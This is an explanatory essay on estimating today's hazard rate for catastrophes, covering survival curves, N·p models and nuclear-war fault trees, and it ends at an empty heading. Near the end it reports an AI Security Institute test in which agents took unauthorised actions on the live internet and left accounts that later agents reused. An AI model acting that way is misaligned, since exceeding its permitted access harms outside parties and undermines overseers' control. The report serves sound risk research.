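# Estimating today's hazard rate for technology-driven catastrophes

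## What a hazard rate is and what is uncertain about it

A hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. Actuaries use hazard rates to describe human mortality, and engineers use them to describe machine failure. Researchers who study global catastrophes apply the same idea to civilisation, asking how likely an engineered pandemic, a nuclear war or a disaster involving artificial intelligence (AI) is now, in a world that has so far avoided it.

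Researchers cannot estimate this hazard rate from past cases, because there are none or almost none. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who works on existential risks (threats of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's potential), told the interviewer Andy Fitch that measuring the probability of a one-in-a-hundred outcome by experiment might take a thousand trials. For catastrophes that can happen only once, he said, people have to work with "evidential probabilities", which rest on the best available evidence and a good deal of inductive reasoning. In practice this means building a model whose inputs may be uncertain by factors of ten or more.

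### From a rate to a probability

Write λ(t) for the hazard rate at time t, with t = 0 for the present. The survival probability S(t) is the chance that no catastrophe has happened by time t, so S(0) = 1. During a short interval dt the catastrophe strikes with probability λ(t)dt if it has not struck before, and S therefore shrinks by the fraction λ(t)dt. Compounding these small losses from now until t gives

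S(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ λ(u) du).

Cumulative risk is the chance of at least one catastrophe by time t, which is 1 − S(t). The literature does not use this term consistently. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024), an economic model of technology and survival, uses it for the integral inside the exponential, which statisticians usually call the cumulative hazard. The integral is not a probability and can grow without limit. When it is small, it nearly equals the probability of catastrophe (an integral of 0.01 corresponds to a probability of 0.00995), but an integral of 1 corresponds to a probability of only 0.63.

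If the rate stays constant, the formula reduces to S(t) = exp(−λt). Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, use this form for asteroids, supervolcanoes and other natural causes of extinction, because the survival records of many groups of species fit a constant risk fairly well. They conclude that the natural rate is likely below one in 870,000 a year, and note that no similar bound applies to dangers our ancestors never faced, such as nuclear or biological warfare. For those dangers, a constant rate is a simplifying assumption that is tolerable over a few years but doubtful over a century.

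Even in this simplest case, a yearly rate gives a poor sense of the risk over a long period unless one calculates it. The table shows the cumulative risk for constant rates of 0.1% and 1% a year.

| Period | 0.1% a year | 1% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| 10 years | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 50 years | 4.9% | 39.3% |
| 100 years | 9.5% | 63.2% |
| 1,000 years | 63.2% | 99.995% |

Multiplying the rate by the number of years works at the top of the table but fails further down. At 1% a year, it would make catastrophe certain within a century, but the true chance of avoiding one is 37%, because each year's 1% applies only if no catastrophe has happened before then. For the same reason, the hazard rate in a distant year differs from today's chance that the catastrophe will happen in that year. With a constant 1% rate, the hazard rate in the 101st year is still 1%, but today's chance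 of the catastrophe happening that year is about 0.37%, because the first hundred years must pass without it.

### Today's rate and this century's risk

Most published figures cover a century or the period up to 2100. The best known is from Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020), which puts the chance of an existential catastrophe in the coming hundred years at about one in six. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025), a literature review, explains that Ord means the number to indicate the right order of magnitude, and that well over half of it comes from a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe from unaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with human ones. Ord puts the chance of catastrophe from engineered pandemics at one in thirty.

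Spread evenly over the century, Ord's one in six comes to about 0.18% a year. But Philip Trammell, discussing his growth model with a reader, remarked that Ord's figure is not the current hazard rate, because most of it is due to developments that Ord expects later in the century. Trammell supposed a current rate of 1% per century as an illustration, and did not defend it as an estimate. He guessed that most of this would come from things that already exist, such as nuclear stockpiles and an unstable climate, and only a small part from research now under way. A rate given "per century" need not last a century, just as a car can travel at 60 miles per hour for five minutes.

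The same risk over a century is compatible with very different hazard rates today. Suppose that in one hypothetical history the hazard rate is 0.18% a year throughout the century, while in another it is 0.01% a year for the first fifty years and 0.35% a year for the next fifty. Both give a cumulative risk of one in six, but their current hazard rates differ by a factor of 18. Estimating today's rate from a century figure therefore requires a view about when the risk arrives, which is especially important for dangers that grow with technology. An estimate of the current rate also needs a date, since one made in 2020 describes the world of 2020.

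It helps to distinguish state risk from transition risk, also called step risk. The distinction appears to come from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, according to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *State vs. step risk*. State risk accrues for as long as some condition lasts. The entry's example is an asteroid strike. Without any effort at deflection, a collision is more likely by 2030 than by 2029 because the exposure is longer. Transition risk arises during a change from one condition to another, and its size does not generally depend on how long the change takes. The entry suggests the development of advanced AI as perhaps the clearest case.

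Transition risks and state risks affect the survival curve differently. *Survivorship curves and existential risk*, a paper from the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, treats a transition as a single impulse of hazard that multiplies the survival probability by a fixed factor. If a transition carries a 10% chance of catastrophe, the survival probability drops to 90% when the transition occurs, whether in year 5 or year 95, and stays there if nothing else threatens. A state risk of 0.1% a year also lowers the survival probability to about 90% after a century, but the decline continues, reaching 82% after two centuries.

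A transition that has not begun adds almost nothing to today's hazard rate, however much it adds to the risk over the century, so a low rate today is compatible with a very dangerous future. Anyone estimating the rate for AI must therefore first decide whether the dangerous transition has started. The classification is also a simplification. Trammell and Aschenbrenner model transition risk as a hazard that rises with the speed of technological development, which means it also has a rate at every moment.

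### Fixing the event

These numbers are meaningful only if the catastrophe is defined. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats an extinction probability as usable only if its time horizon, assumptions and endpoint are clear. Otherwise, two estimates may disagree merely because they concern different circumstances.

Definitions of a global catastrophe differ widely. ÓhÉigeartaigh lists one proposal that counts any disaster killing 10 million people or costing 10 trillion dollars, and another, from the Global Challenges Foundation, that sets the threshold at 10% of the world's population, or roughly 800 million people today. The 1918 influenza killed an estimated 17 to 100 million people, between 1% and 5% of humanity. It counts as a global catastrophe only under the first definition, so the second yields a lower rate from the same historical record.

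Nuclear weapons are a sharper example. The United States used them in war twice, in August 1945, so "any use in war" has precedents. The Existential-Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, in which specialists and forecasters with good track records debated their predictions, asked about much rarer events. According to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk*, the tournament defined nuclear catastrophe as incidents involving nuclear weapons killing more than 10% of all living humans within five years, and nuclear extinction as the human population ending or falling below 5,000. Each more severe outcome requires more things to go wrong. Climate modellers, for instance, disagree about how much soot burning cities would send into the upper atmosphere, and hence about how many people would starve after a nuclear exchange. ÓhÉigeartaigh judges that nuclear war appears unlikely to cause extinction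 directly.

The tournament's forecasts for all causes together show roughly how much the threshold matters. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median specialist gave a 20% chance of catastrophe by 2100 and a 6% chance of extinction, while the median superforecaster (the participants chosen for their accuracy on short-range questions) gave 9% and 1%. Converted into average rates over the 78 years in question, the specialists' figures are about 0.29% and 0.08% a year, and the superforecasters' about 0.12% and 0.013%. The rate for catastrophe is therefore about 3.6 times the rate for extinction among specialists, and about nine times among superforecasters. These are averages up to 2100, so for the reasons above they are not current rates either.

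### Chance, parameters and structure

Once the event is defined, several kinds of uncertainty remain, and it helps to distinguish them. Hard drives are a good example because they fail often enough for us to count the failures. Amer and Long (2026), in *Drive Failure and Lifetime Simulation in the Backblaze Drive Statistics Corpus, 2013–2026*, studied about 500,000 drives and 32,000 failures. They explain that a hazard rate of 2% a year means about 20 failures a year among 1,000 drives of the same age. Even someone who knows the rate exactly can't tell which drives will fail, because that is a matter of chance.

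Parameter uncertainty means not knowing the rate or the quantities that determine it. If a drive model has failed twice in its first 100 drive-years, the natural estimate is again 2% a year, but Amer and Long call this figure very uncertain, and there is no such estimate for a model that nobody has run yet. More data would reduce this uncertainty. Civilisation is like the drive model with a short record, except that we have only one civilisation to observe, and it may not survive its first failure.

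Structural uncertainty is uncertainty about which causes a model should include and how the hazard rate changes over time. With thirteen years of daily records, Amer and Long found that models with similar three-year forecasts gave fifteen-year survival probabilities up to 18 percentage points apart. For civilisation, the gap can be much larger. Sepulveda-Jimenez's median estimates of the probability of an unrecoverable collapse within 1,000 years ranged from about 1% to about 49% across several assumed shapes of the hazard rate. The spread between models was wider than the uncertainty within them.

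A thousand-year horizon is a hard test. Much of that disagreement concerns how the rate will change in future centuries. Someone estimating only today's rate can ignore that part, but must still choose a model for the present. The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, fitted a trend to data on terrorist attacks and extended it to human extinction, which gave a probability of 3 in a billion for the next 50 years. The observed trend covered three orders of magnitude and the extension another seven. Bending the fitted line very slightly would have changed the result about a thousandfold, and titotal advises readers not to take the number very seriously.

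Chance and parameter uncertainty can produce the same risk over one year but different risks over longer periods. Suppose the rate is either 0.1% or 1% a year, with equal probability. The risk for the coming year is about 0.55%, just as if the rate were known to be 0.55%. Over a century, a known rate of 0.55% gives a cumulative risk of 42%, but the uncertain rate gives 36%, because the worlds that last for decades are mostly those in which the rate was low all along. A commenter on Ismam's *Existential risk modelling with continuous time Markov chains* raised this point about Ord's figures, which already include doubt about the underlying rate. A model that compounds them as though they were known rates will therefore overstate the risk in later periods.

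### Quantities uncertain by large factors

Parameter uncertainty is usually represented by a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the quantity follows a bell curve. Suppose someone thinks a rate is around 0.01% a year but could easily be ten times higher or lower. Under a lognormal distribution, the rate is as likely to be ten times higher as ten times lower, and it cannot be negative. An ordinary bell curve is symmetric in absolute terms, so it would put part of the probability below zero. The lognormal also suits models that multiply quantities, such as the number of actors able to cause a catastrophe and the yearly chance that any one of them does, because the product of independent lognormal factors is also lognormal.

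The median and mean of a lognormal distribution can be far apart. The median has half the probability on either side, and for this distribution it equals the geometric mean, which is found by averaging the logarithms of the values and converting back. The arithmetic mean is the sum of the possible values, each weighted by its probability, so a small chance of a very high rate raises it. It equals the median times exp(σ²/2), where σ is the standard deviation of the rate's natural logarithm.

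Suppose the median rate is 0.01% a year, or one in 10,000. If the central 90% of the distribution runs from a tenth of the median to ten times the median, σ is 1.40 and the mean is 0.027% a year, less than three times the median. If it runs from a hundredth to a hundred times the median, σ is 2.80 and the mean rises to 0.5% a year, or one in 200. The mean is then fifty times the median, and about 92% of the probability lies below the mean, so the choice to report the median or the mean needs its own justification.

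We start with a model that gives a rate per year, assign ranges to its parameters, and average the rate over those ranges. We then correct the estimate using the years that have passed without a catastrophe. Because the rate changes as technology grows, we estimate its path over time. From that path we can derive a planning horizon and test how much the result depends on the assumptions.

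## Choosing a model that gives a rate per year

The simplest model of a technology-driven catastrophe multiplies the number of actors who could cause it by the chance that a given actor does so in a year. It suits dangers in which many people or groups have similar capabilities and each could act alone, such as the misuse of biotechnology. It works poorly for nuclear war, which would probably start through a sequence of alarms, misjudgements and decisions involving a few governments. For dangers of that kind, risk analysts use fault trees, which break a catastrophe down into the events that could start it and the safeguards that would have to fail.

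### Actors times probability

Let N be the number of actors capable of causing the catastrophe, and p the chance that a given one of them causes it within a year. One actor gets through a year without causing it with probability 1 − p. If the actors behave independently of one another, all N of them get through t years with probability

S(t) = (1 − p)^(N·t).

This is the constant-rate survival curve exp(−λt) in another notation. Since (1 − p)^(N·t) equals exp(N·t·ln(1 − p)), the hazard rate is λ = −N·ln(1 − p). For small p, −ln(1 − p) equals p plus a remainder of about p²/2, which leaves

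λ ≈ N·p.

The approximation is accurate for any N, as long as p is small. At p = 1% it underestimates the rate by about 0.5%, and at one in a million the error is negligible. As with any hazard rate, N·p is close to the probability of catastrophe in a year only when N·p is small.

The starkest version of the argument behind this model comes from work on the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of alien civilisations if there is nothing special about ours. Cooper (2013), in *Bioterrorism and the Fermi Paradox*, argues that any species able to build rockets will almost immediately use its computers to work out its own genetic chemistry, and will destroy itself when some individual designs a pathogen that kills everyone. If enough people are able to do this, even a tiny chance per person adds up to near certainty that someone will.

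It is easy to underestimate how small each person's chance of ending civilisation would have to be for civilisation to last. Suppose that ten billion people were all capable of ending it, and that each had a one in ten million chance of doing so each year. The rate, N·p, would then be 1,000 a year. The average waiting time at a constant rate λ is 1/λ, so civilisation would last about nine hours on average. Cooper's argument is therefore of little use for estimating the present rate until someone specifies how many people have the capability now and how many of them would use it.

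Sotos (2019), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, models this argument with two parameters, one for a civilisation's biotechnology (N here) and one for its psychology and social conditions (p). He shows that the expected lifetime is less than the inverse of their product. This agrees with the derivation above, because −ln(1 − p) is always slightly greater than p, so 1/λ is slightly less than 1/(N·p). He used PubMed, a database of biomedical publications, to inform the biotechnology parameter. The model gave a median survival time for human civilisation of decades to centuries, even with optimistic values for the psychological and social parameter.

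A constant hazard rate λ equals ln 2 divided by the median lifetime. A median of 50 years gives a rate of 1.4% a year, and a median of 500 years gives 0.14%. Sotos also calculates that only one civilisation in 10²⁴ would survive to 80 times the median. This follows from assuming a constant rate, since halving a number 80 times divides it by about 10²⁴, so it adds no evidence about biotechnology.

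Publication records give some idea of how many people work with a technique, although publishing in biology is a long way from being able to cause a global catastrophe. No comparable database exists for the other input, the chance that a capable person would cause one. Sotos's result is best read as a conditional claim that if the capability spreads to many people, and each has even a small independent chance of using it, the expected lifetime is short.

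### What the multiplication assumes

Sotos treats the actors as equal and independent, and assumes that one use is enough to cause the catastrophe. Equality matters least of these assumptions, because if the actors differ, the hazard rate is still close to the sum of their individual chances, which is N times the average chance. But the average can be far from the typical actor's chance. Suppose that 99 actors each have a yearly chance of one in 100 million and one actor has a chance of one in 10,000. The average is then about one in a million, which is a hundred times the typical actor's chance, and 99% of the risk comes from that one actor. Someone who estimates p by imagining an ordinary scientist will miss most of the risk.

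N should count independent decision-makers, which may be individuals, groups or governments. A hundred people who each have p = 0.01% produce a rate of about 1% a year if they decide separately. If they all belong to one organisation and act only on a common order, they count as one decision-maker and the rate is 0.01%. If one attack inspires others, however, p rises after the first attempt, and a constant p no longer describes the danger.

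The assumption of one decisive use is harmless if p includes the chance that an attack passes the threshold for the catastrophe. Otherwise, the model counts every failed or limited attack as the end of civilisation. Sotos's basic model also holds N constant, although the worry is that N will grow. This matters little for today's rate, because the calculation uses only the current N.

The worked example uses this model for a deliberately released engineered pandemic that kills at least 10% of humanity. N is the number of independent actors who could cause such a pandemic today, and p is the average chance that one of them does so in a year. We can split p further, into the chance that a capable actor makes a serious attempt and the chance that an attempt passes the 10% threshold. If these are one in 10,000 and one in 100, p is one in a million. With 100 capable actors,

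λ = N·p = 100 × 0.000001 = 0.0001 a year,

or 0.01%. These numbers are placeholders until we have ranges for N and p. They also show that the rate does not identify its inputs, since 10,000 actors with a chance of one in 100 million each would give the same result. The two situations call for different policies, and they may develop differently as technology spreads.

### Learning from partial failures

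The worked example is weak because hardly any data bear directly on p. But when a catastrophe requires several steps, the first may have happened often enough for its rate to be estimated from data. Hellman's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* illustrates this with Concorde, which had no fatal accident until July 2000. A tyre then burst on runway debris and ruptured a fuel tank, the fuel caught fire, and the aircraft crashed. Before that day, Concorde's tyres had been failing between ten and a hundred times as often as those of subsonic aircraft, and more than 10% of the failures had punctured a tank. Engineers could have estimated the probabilities of the remaining steps from fires on other aircraft.

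Hellman had applied this approach to nuclear war in 2008. Baum, de Neufville and Barrett (2018), in *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, write his model for a war between the United States and Russia as

λ = λ₀ × P₁ × P₂ × P₃,

where λ₀ is the yearly rate of events that could start a crisis like the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, P₁ the chance that such an event becomes a crisis, P₂ the chance that the crisis leads to the use of a nuclear weapon, and P₃ the chance that this use escalates to full-scale war. Each probability is conditional on the step before it. Hellman counted three possible initiating events in about fifty years, one of which had led to a crisis, so he set λ₀ at 0.06 and P₁ at 0.33. Their product is one crisis every fifty years. For the later steps there were no cases to count, and according to Baum and colleagues he used a range from 0.1 to 0.5 for each.

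Multiplying the low ends gives 0.02% a year and multiplying the high ends gives 0.5%. In a later account, Hellman puts the lower end of P₂ at 0.01, which would reduce the bottom of the range to 0.002%. Nearly all of the spread comes from the second half of the chain, because history constrains the first half.

### A fault tree for nuclear war by mistake

A fault tree combines several routes to disaster, whereas a chain describes only one. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) uses one to model wars in which the United States or Russia mistakes a false alarm for an attack and launches what its leaders believe is a counterattack. The model excludes deliberate first strikes and unauthorised launches.

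In a fault tree, an OR gate joins alternative causes and an AND gate joins conditions that must all hold. The arithmetic follows from treating false alarms as random events with constant average rates. At an OR gate, the rates add up. At an AND gate, the rate of the initiating event is multiplied by the probability of each further condition. If alarms of type i arrive xᵢ times a year, and the conditions for war after such an alarm have probabilities pᵢ₁, pᵢ₂ and so on, then

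λ = Σᵢ (xᵢ × pᵢ₁ × pᵢ₂ × …).

The model starts with alarms. When one American sensor system indicates a possible missile attack, operators hold a Missile Display Conference to check the signal. They held between 43 and 255 of these a year from 1977 to 1983. If a different kind of sensor seems to confirm the signal, they call a Threat Assessment Conference. They called two a year in three of those years and none in the other four. Barrett and colleagues assumed that Russian rates and procedures were similar. They added another kind of alarm, a nuclear terrorist attack that one country mistakes for an attack by the other.

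Next, they distinguished crisis from calm. They assumed that the yearly chance of a crisis between the two countries was most likely 2% and at most 6%, with an average of 2.7%, and that a crisis would last 13 to 30 days. On average, the two countries would therefore be in crisis about 0.16% of the time, or about 14 hours a year.

Barrett and colleagues assumed that in calm times only an alarm confirmed by a second kind of sensor is serious, but that in a crisis an unconfirmed alarm can also become serious if operators cannot explain it before leaders run out of time to respond. If the time needed to explain an alarm is exponentially distributed with a mean of y minutes, the chance that the alarm remains unexplained after w minutes is exp(−w/y). Their most likely value for y is 3.5 minutes. Their central figures for an American alarm in a crisis give operators 20.25 minutes to explain it if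 the apparent missile was launched from land, and 3.25 minutes if it was launched from a nearby submarine. The alarm would remain unexplained 0.3% of the time in the first case and 40% of the time in the second.

The next condition is that the alarm is escalated to a Missile Attack Conference, which brings in the president. No such conference is known to have taken place in the United States, so Barrett and colleagues used a formula for events that have not happened in n opportunities. It gives an average chance of 1/(n + 2).

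Finally, leaders must decide to launch. For calm times, the only comparable case was in 1995, when a Norwegian research rocket set off a Russian alarm and Russia's leaders decided not to launch. With n = 1, the formula gives an average launch probability of one in three. For a crisis, Barrett and colleagues found no applicable case and treated every probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely, which gives an average of one half.

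Average values give a rough estimate for the calm branch. Two countries with 0.86 confirmed alarms a year each would have about 63 in 37 years, the period over which Barrett and colleagues assumed their description of the system held. If none was promoted, the average chance of promotion is about 1.5%. Multiplying 1.7 alarms a year by 1.5% and by one third gives about 0.9% a year.

The alarm rate almost cancels out of this result, because halving it would also halve the number of past alarms that ended safely and so nearly double the estimated chance of promotion. Barrett and colleagues noticed this effect when they tried lower alarm rates in the full model. Although the model includes details about sensors and conferences, the calm estimate depends mainly on how long the system has run without a promoted alarm and on a launch probability derived from one incident.

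### Two cases for calm times

Analysts disagree about whether leaders would ever believe a warning of attack in calm times. Barrett and colleagues therefore ran their model in two versions, drawing 10,000 sets of values from the ranges for the inputs. In the case they call "Danger Calm", a launch is possible at any time. In "Safe Calm", it is possible only in a crisis. Their preprint of June 2013 gives these annual probabilities of inadvertent nuclear war:

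| Case | Median | Mean | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger Calm | 0.9% | 2% | 0.02% to 7% |
| Safe Calm | 0.3% | 1% | 0.001% to 5% |

Both distributions have long upper tails, which is why the means are two or three times the medians. The lower ends of the intervals differ much more than the upper ends. If a launch requires a crisis and crises have become almost impossible, hardly any route to inadvertent war remains.

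Crises account for about half of the mean risk in the Danger Calm case, although they occupy little of the time. Under Safe Calm, a mean annual probability of 1% and a mean crisis rate of 2.7% imply that, very roughly, one crisis in three ends in a launch. This fraction is high in large part because of the assumption that leaders who face a serious alarm in a crisis are as likely to launch as not.

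The table gives averages over a year in which a crisis may or may not occur. These averages suit a plan covering the next year, since nobody knows whether a crisis will come. An estimate of the hazard rate today should use what is known about the current state of relations. If relations are known to be calm, the rate is zero under Safe Calm and around 1% a year under Danger Calm.

Barrett and colleagues trust ranges and trends more than particular values. Their false-alarm data were about thirty years old and came only from the United States. The wide distributions they used for poorly known probabilities probably exaggerate some of them, while leaving failure modes out of the tree lowers the total. They also assumed that a terrorist attack would coincide with a crisis only by chance, although terrorists might deliberately attack during one.

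The model is more persuasive as a guide to where a safeguard would help. If both countries credibly moved their missile submarines away from each other's coasts, leaders would have more time to check an alarm, and the median estimate would fall from 0.9% to 0.3% a year in the Danger Calm case and from 0.3% to 0.03% in the Safe Calm case. Keeping both countries' forces at lowered alert half of the time cuts the estimated risk by about half. These comparisons still depend on the structure of the tree, but an error that raises every estimate by the same factor doesn't change them.

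### Hellman's simpler estimate

Hellman now prefers a simpler model that estimates the rate of major crises directly, without a separate step for initiating events, because fewer parameters leave less room for error and unconscious bias. He puts the risk of a major nuclear war, by any route, on the order of 1% a year, meaning between a third of a percent and 3%.

He reaches this figure by ruling out the orders of magnitude on either side. He considers 10% a year too high because the world had survived 66 years of nuclear deterrence, counted from 1955. He considers 0.1% a year too low because it would mean that current policies could continue for about a thousand years before the danger became substantial. One major crisis in 66 years suggests about fifteen in a thousand years, and he thinks at least one of fifteen crises like the one in 1962 would probably end in nuclear war.

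The lower limit therefore depends on how dangerous a major crisis is. One crisis every 66 years is a rate of 1.5% a year, so about 7% of crises would have to end in nuclear war for crises alone to produce a war rate of 0.1% a year. Participants in the decisions of 1962 disagreed widely about the risk. President Kennedy later put the odds of war between one in three and even, while his adviser McGeorge Bundy put the risk of a nuclear exchange at one in 100. Kennedy's odds imply a rate between 0.5% and 0.8% a year from such crises, if any war between the two powers is counted as nuclear. Bundy's imply 0.015%, well below Hellman's lower limit. Other routes to war would add to both figures, but Hellman's argument for the limit is based on crises.

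Hellman's 1% is close to the Danger Calm median of 0.9%. Barrett and colleagues compare the two figures and point out that Hellman's covers all causes, whereas theirs covers only false alarms. If both were accurate, deliberate attacks and every other route would contribute almost nothing. The two estimates are also not fully independent, because Barrett and colleagues took their range for the rate of crises from Hellman's earlier work.

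### Covering every route to nuclear war

Baum and colleagues extended the fault tree to nuclear war between any states. They sort wars into those in which a state knowingly strikes first and those in which it wrongly believes that it is already under nuclear attack. With λ_T for the rate of threats that could provoke an intentional first strike, λ_F for the rate of false beliefs about an attack, and P_T and P_F for the chances that these lead to a launch, the total is

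λ = λ_T × P_T + λ_F × P_F.

The intentional branch contains six scenarios, in which a direct conventional war, a proxy war or a crisis short of war escalates either deliberately or inadvertently. The mistaken branch contains eight. Four begin with a nuclear explosion that is not an act of war, such as an accident or a terrorist attack, and four begin with a false alarm caused by a military exercise, a harmless event, human error or a technical fault.

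International tension affects both branches. It makes threats and some kinds of false alarm more frequent, and it makes leaders more likely to act on them, so multiplying yearly averages can give a badly wrong answer. Suppose crises take up 1% of the time. In calm periods, alarms occur at a rate of one a year, each with a 0.1% chance of causing a launch. In crises, they occur at a rate of ten a year, each with a 10% chance. The average launch rate is 1.1% a year, but multiplying the average alarm rate by the average launch probability gives only 0.2%, because alarms cluster at the times when each one is most likely to cause a launch. Using separate branches for calm and crisis avoids this error.

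Baum and colleagues compiled 60 historical incidents to inform such a model, but declined to calculate a probability from them. Historians disagree about how close the incidents came to war. In one, American ships forced a Soviet submarine to the surface during the Cuban missile crisis. By some accounts, the captain ordered his crew to prepare a nuclear torpedo and another officer dissuaded him. Hellman considers a 25% chance of nuclear use reasonable if these accounts are correct. Baum and colleagues also cite an account in which the submarine never came close to firing the torpedo. A longer list of near misses improves the estimate of how often dangerous situations arise, but the probabilities of the later steps toward war remain open to dispute.

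### Adding causes and averaging models

Nuclear war and an engineered pandemic are separate causes of catastrophe, and either could happen this year. To get through t years, humanity must avoid both. If their rates are λ₁ and λ₂, and neither affects the other, the chance of avoiding both is

exp(−λ₁t) × exp(−λ₂t) = exp(−(λ₁ + λ₂)t),

so the combined hazard rate is the sum. The same rule joins the branches of a fault tree. In the worked example, a laboratory accident that could cause an equally severe pandemic would be a further cause, with its own number of laboratories and its own yearly chance per laboratory, and its rate would be added to N·p.

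Probabilities over long periods do not add in this way. If one cause has a rate of 1% a year and another 0.5%, their separate probabilities over a century are 63% and 39%, which sum to more than 100%. Adding the rates first gives 1.5% a year and a cumulative risk of 78%. Rates at a given moment can still be added when the causes affect each other, but each rate must then describe current conditions. For instance, if a pandemic made nuclear war more likely, the nuclear rate would have to rise once the pandemic began.

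Danger Calm and Safe Calm are rival descriptions of the same world, and at most one of them is right about whether a launch can happen in calm times. Adding their means of 2% and 1% would therefore count the crisis risk twice. The means should instead be averaged, weighted by how likely each description is to be right. Equal weights give 1.5% a year, while treating Safe Calm as three times as likely as Danger Calm gives 1.25%.

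If two sources of risk could exist together, an analyst can add their rates, provided that they do not overlap. Hellman's estimate for all routes to nuclear war already includes false alarms, so adding Barrett and colleagues' rate to it would count false alarms twice. If accepting one model means rejecting the other, the analyst weights each by its plausibility. When both situations arise, the analyst first adds the rates for the causes within each model and then averages the totals using those weights. Choosing the weights and reporting disagreement between models are harder.

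### Matching the method to the danger

Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, reviewed 67 published claims about the probability of existential hazards. They rated each method for rigour, for its handling of uncertainty, for how easily a small research group could apply it, and for its usefulness to policymakers. The ratings are informal judgements by the three of them. Those most relevant to the choice of a model are:

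| Method | Rigour | Uncertainty | Ease of use | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy models and extrapolation | Low | Low | High | Low |
| Fault trees | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Bayesian networks | High/medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Adapted large-scale models | High | High | Very low | High |
| Individual judgement | Low/medium | Very low | High | Low |
| Opinion surveys | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
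| Structured expert elicitation | High/medium | Medium | Low | Medium |

The N·p model and Hellman's 2008 chain are both toy models in this classification. Beard and colleagues see such models as useful for stimulating research and for giving a starting estimate to revise as evidence comes in. Anyone can inspect and replace the inputs, but that does not make them objective. Two groups of researchers estimated the risk of a pandemic from research that makes influenza viruses more dangerous. Both used the same toy model, multiplying the chance of a laboratory infection by the chance that it would escape control, but their results differed by more than seven orders of magnitude.

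Fault trees require more knowledge of the system, but they show which safeguards matter. They work poorly where parts of the system influence one another. A Bayesian network can represent such influences because it gives every event a table of probabilities that depend on the events leading to it. It can also incorporate new evidence. In the nuclear case, a single variable for international tension could affect alarms, promotions and launch decisions together. But someone must supply all those conditional probabilities, and where data are sparse, the modeller's initial guesses can dominate the result. As of 2020, Beard and colleagues knew of no direct application of Bayesian networks to existential risk.

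Large-scale models of climate, asteroids or epidemics work best for catastrophes similar to the ones they were built to simulate. In the worked example, an epidemic model might be used to study how often an outbreak would pass the 10% threshold. It can't be used to estimate how many people intend to start an outbreak, so that part of p has to come from judgement.

Every method relies on judgement somewhere, but that judgement can be gathered systematically. In the Delphi technique, experts give estimates and reasons, read an anonymous summary of the others' responses, and then revise their answers. Beard and colleagues think researchers should use this kind of structured elicitation much more, although it takes time and the panel may share the same biases. Structured elicitation can supply a whole estimate or a single input, such as the launch probability in a fault tree.

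For disasters caused by AI, every source in their review relied at least partly on opinion without direct reference to a model or data. The choice of model depends on the danger. Deliberate misuse by people with access to a powerful system fits the form N·p. A fault tree fits an accident that happens only if developers miss a fault, monitoring fails and nobody can shut the system down. Those three failures may well share a cause.

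## Setting ranges for the parameters

Nobody knows the true value of N or p, so an analyst gives each one a probability distribution over its possible values. If the relevant event has happened often, the analyst can base most of the distribution on a count of past occurrences. Otherwise the analyst has to rely on similar cases or ask people for their judgement. Most models of catastrophe combine these sources.

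### Rates from counts

If an event happened k times in T years, the natural estimate of its rate is k/T. To get a distribution for the rate, we can assume that the events occur independently at a constant rate. One common method then gives a gamma distribution, a skewed curve over positive numbers, with a mean of (k + ½)/T. The extra ½ comes from the method's starting assumption about the rate. It has little effect after several events, but if there have been none, it determines the mean, which is then ½/T.

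The relative width of the range depends on the number of events, so a long record with one event still gives only a rough estimate of the rate. For the six American Threat Assessment Conferences of 1977 to 1983, the gamma distribution puts 90% of the probability between 0.42 and 1.6 a year, a factor of about four. For Hellman's single major crisis in 66 years, the 90% range runs from 0.27% to 5.9% a year, a factor of 22. The 32,000 hard-drive failures that Amer and Long studied would determine the overall failure rate to within about 1%.

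### Why a frequency per test run is not a yearly rate

A count also needs the right kind of exposure. Recent incidents with AI agents (AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) show how hard this can be to find. In July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, discovered that some agents had gone beyond their task during a cybersecurity test. In 10 of the 122 runs covered by AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took unauthorised action on the live internet against real people or organisations. AISI found no resulting harm. The testers had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse.

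Ten in 122 is 8% per run, which has no unit of time. A yearly rate of catastrophe for the whole world would need two more quantities:

λ = r × q × c,

where r is the number of comparable runs in the world each year, q the chance that a run leads to unauthorised action, and c the chance that such a run ends in the catastrophe. AISI's figures bear only on q. With a thousand comparable runs a year, a q of 8% would mean 80 runs with unauthorised action, and with a million it would mean 80,000. Nobody has counted r, and AISI stresses that its test conditions do not reflect how developers release these models to the public. For c there are no data at all.

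Even the estimate of q is fragile. AISI tested seven models, and Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for nine of the ten runs, out of its 43 attempts (21%). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for the other one, out of 35 attempts, and the remaining five models had none in 44. The overall 8% therefore depends on how many runs the testers happened to give each model. The runs were also not independent, because one agent left behind instructions and accounts that later agents found and used. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the challenge look impossible to solve by permitted means.

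OpenAI and Anthropic have also reported incidents recently, but counting published incidents per year would not solve the problem, because the count depends on how many tests companies run, how closely they watch them and what they choose to disclose. AISI noticed the behaviour through general security monitoring and is now checking past evaluations for cases it may have missed. The incidents show that current models can behave this way, and they rule out a q near zero for Mythos 5 under these conditions. AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely the behaviour is elsewhere.

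### Borrowing from similar cases

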